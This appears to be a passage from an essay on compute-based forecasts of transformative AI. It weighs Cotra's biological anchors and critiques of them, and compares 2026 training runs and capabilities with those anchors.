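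The critic's main example is the computation done by individual nematodes, which seems irrelevant to how humans evolved. A forecaster who includes it may be choosing the other numbers just as badly. Alexander had argued that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and that using only the middle anchor barely changes the date. The critic compares this to an economist whose growth forecast includes both the end of the world and the arrival of generous aliens. Even if the two cancel, including them is a reason to distrust the rest of the forecast.

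Counting the worms' computation is a serious problem for a best guess but not for an upper bound. If that computation was irrelevant, the bound is higher than necessary but still valid. Cotra's model used the same figure as both a best guess and an upper bound.

The critic also argues that reasoning models, which do much more computation before answering, are the sort of new method that Yudkowsky said would upset the forecast. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index of AI capabilities sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when these models emerged. Alexander accepts that something changed in 2024 but thinks the change was too small to count as a new paradigm. A reader of the critic's post added that using more computation to answer soon becomes expensive, so it can't replace growth in training for long. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's median was too late. He had expected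 either deep learning to succeed quickly or a new paradigm to overtake it, and so far progress has come mostly from deep learning.

Yudkowsky was also suspicious because Cotra's forecast of 2052 was 32 years away. According to a half-serious law attributed to Charles Platt, forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. When Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts, it didn't match the law well, though it came closer once he removed predictions later than 2100. Karnofsky replied that forecasters may have been right for several decades to put human-level AI a few decades away. He thought Moravec's 1988 forecast looked impressive compared with the common view that AI was too remote to think about.

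### The largest training runs of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training computation of any notable model, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database. A larger run may already have taken place, because about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. The table compares Astra's training computation with the biological figures.

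| Computation | FLOP | Compared with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A brain growing up, at 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 | about 900 times less |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | the same |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 11 times more |
| Cotra's short-horizon anchor | 10^32 | 100,000 times more |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 100 trillion times more |

Cotra's anchors describe training with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient in each of the next six years, matching Astra with 2020 algorithms would take about 7 × 10^29 FLOP. That is more than the lifetime anchor but about 1/150 of the short-horizon anchor.

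Some leading models used much less training compute than Astra. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that most Claude models released in 2026 took at most 10^26 FLOP to train, including the later stages of training. A reply points out that the company's largest models could still have used more.

The computation totals for AI models and for evolution don't cover the same things. The evolution anchor includes every animal with a nervous system, even those whose descendants died out. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* defines a model's total as only its own initial training and fine-tuning. A fair comparison with evolution's search would also include the experiments and abandoned models that taught researchers how to build it.

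Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run of 10^41 FLOP would be about 20 years away, but limits on energy and money will probably slow the growth.

Systems trained with this much computation can already do difficult intellectual work. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026), Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics right. Also in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November.

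Performance on ordinary paid work is less even. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports scores of 41% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Astra. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025.

Forecasters disagree about what comes next. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and the progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, Erdil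 gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, which is still 20 years before Karnofsky's date for even odds of transformative AI.

### What early success would test

If developers create transformative AI with 10^29 FLOP, then D is at most 10^29, and so also at most 10^41. Their success would confirm that 10^41 FLOP is enough, but it would not be evidence about whether rerunning evolution would have worked.

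Someone would have to run the simulation to test the evolutionary argument itself. If it used 10^41 FLOP and produced nothing intelligent, that would be evidence that the simulation left out something important or that evolution on Earth produced intelligence by luck.

Failures with less suitable methods don't test the bound from brains either. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, developers have already used about 900 times a growing brain's computation on a single model without producing transformative AI. But the bound concerns a simulated brain that starts with a newborn's structure, and nobody knows how to build one. Developers could have more than enough computation to run that simulation while D(K) remains higher than the amount it requires.

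Early success does test forecasts that give probabilities. Cotra's model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030. If it arrives by then, the evidence will favour a forecast of 50% over the model's by about six to one. Karnofsky gave a 50% chance of it by 2060. If it hasn't arrived by then, the evidence will favour a forecast of 25% over his by only three to two.
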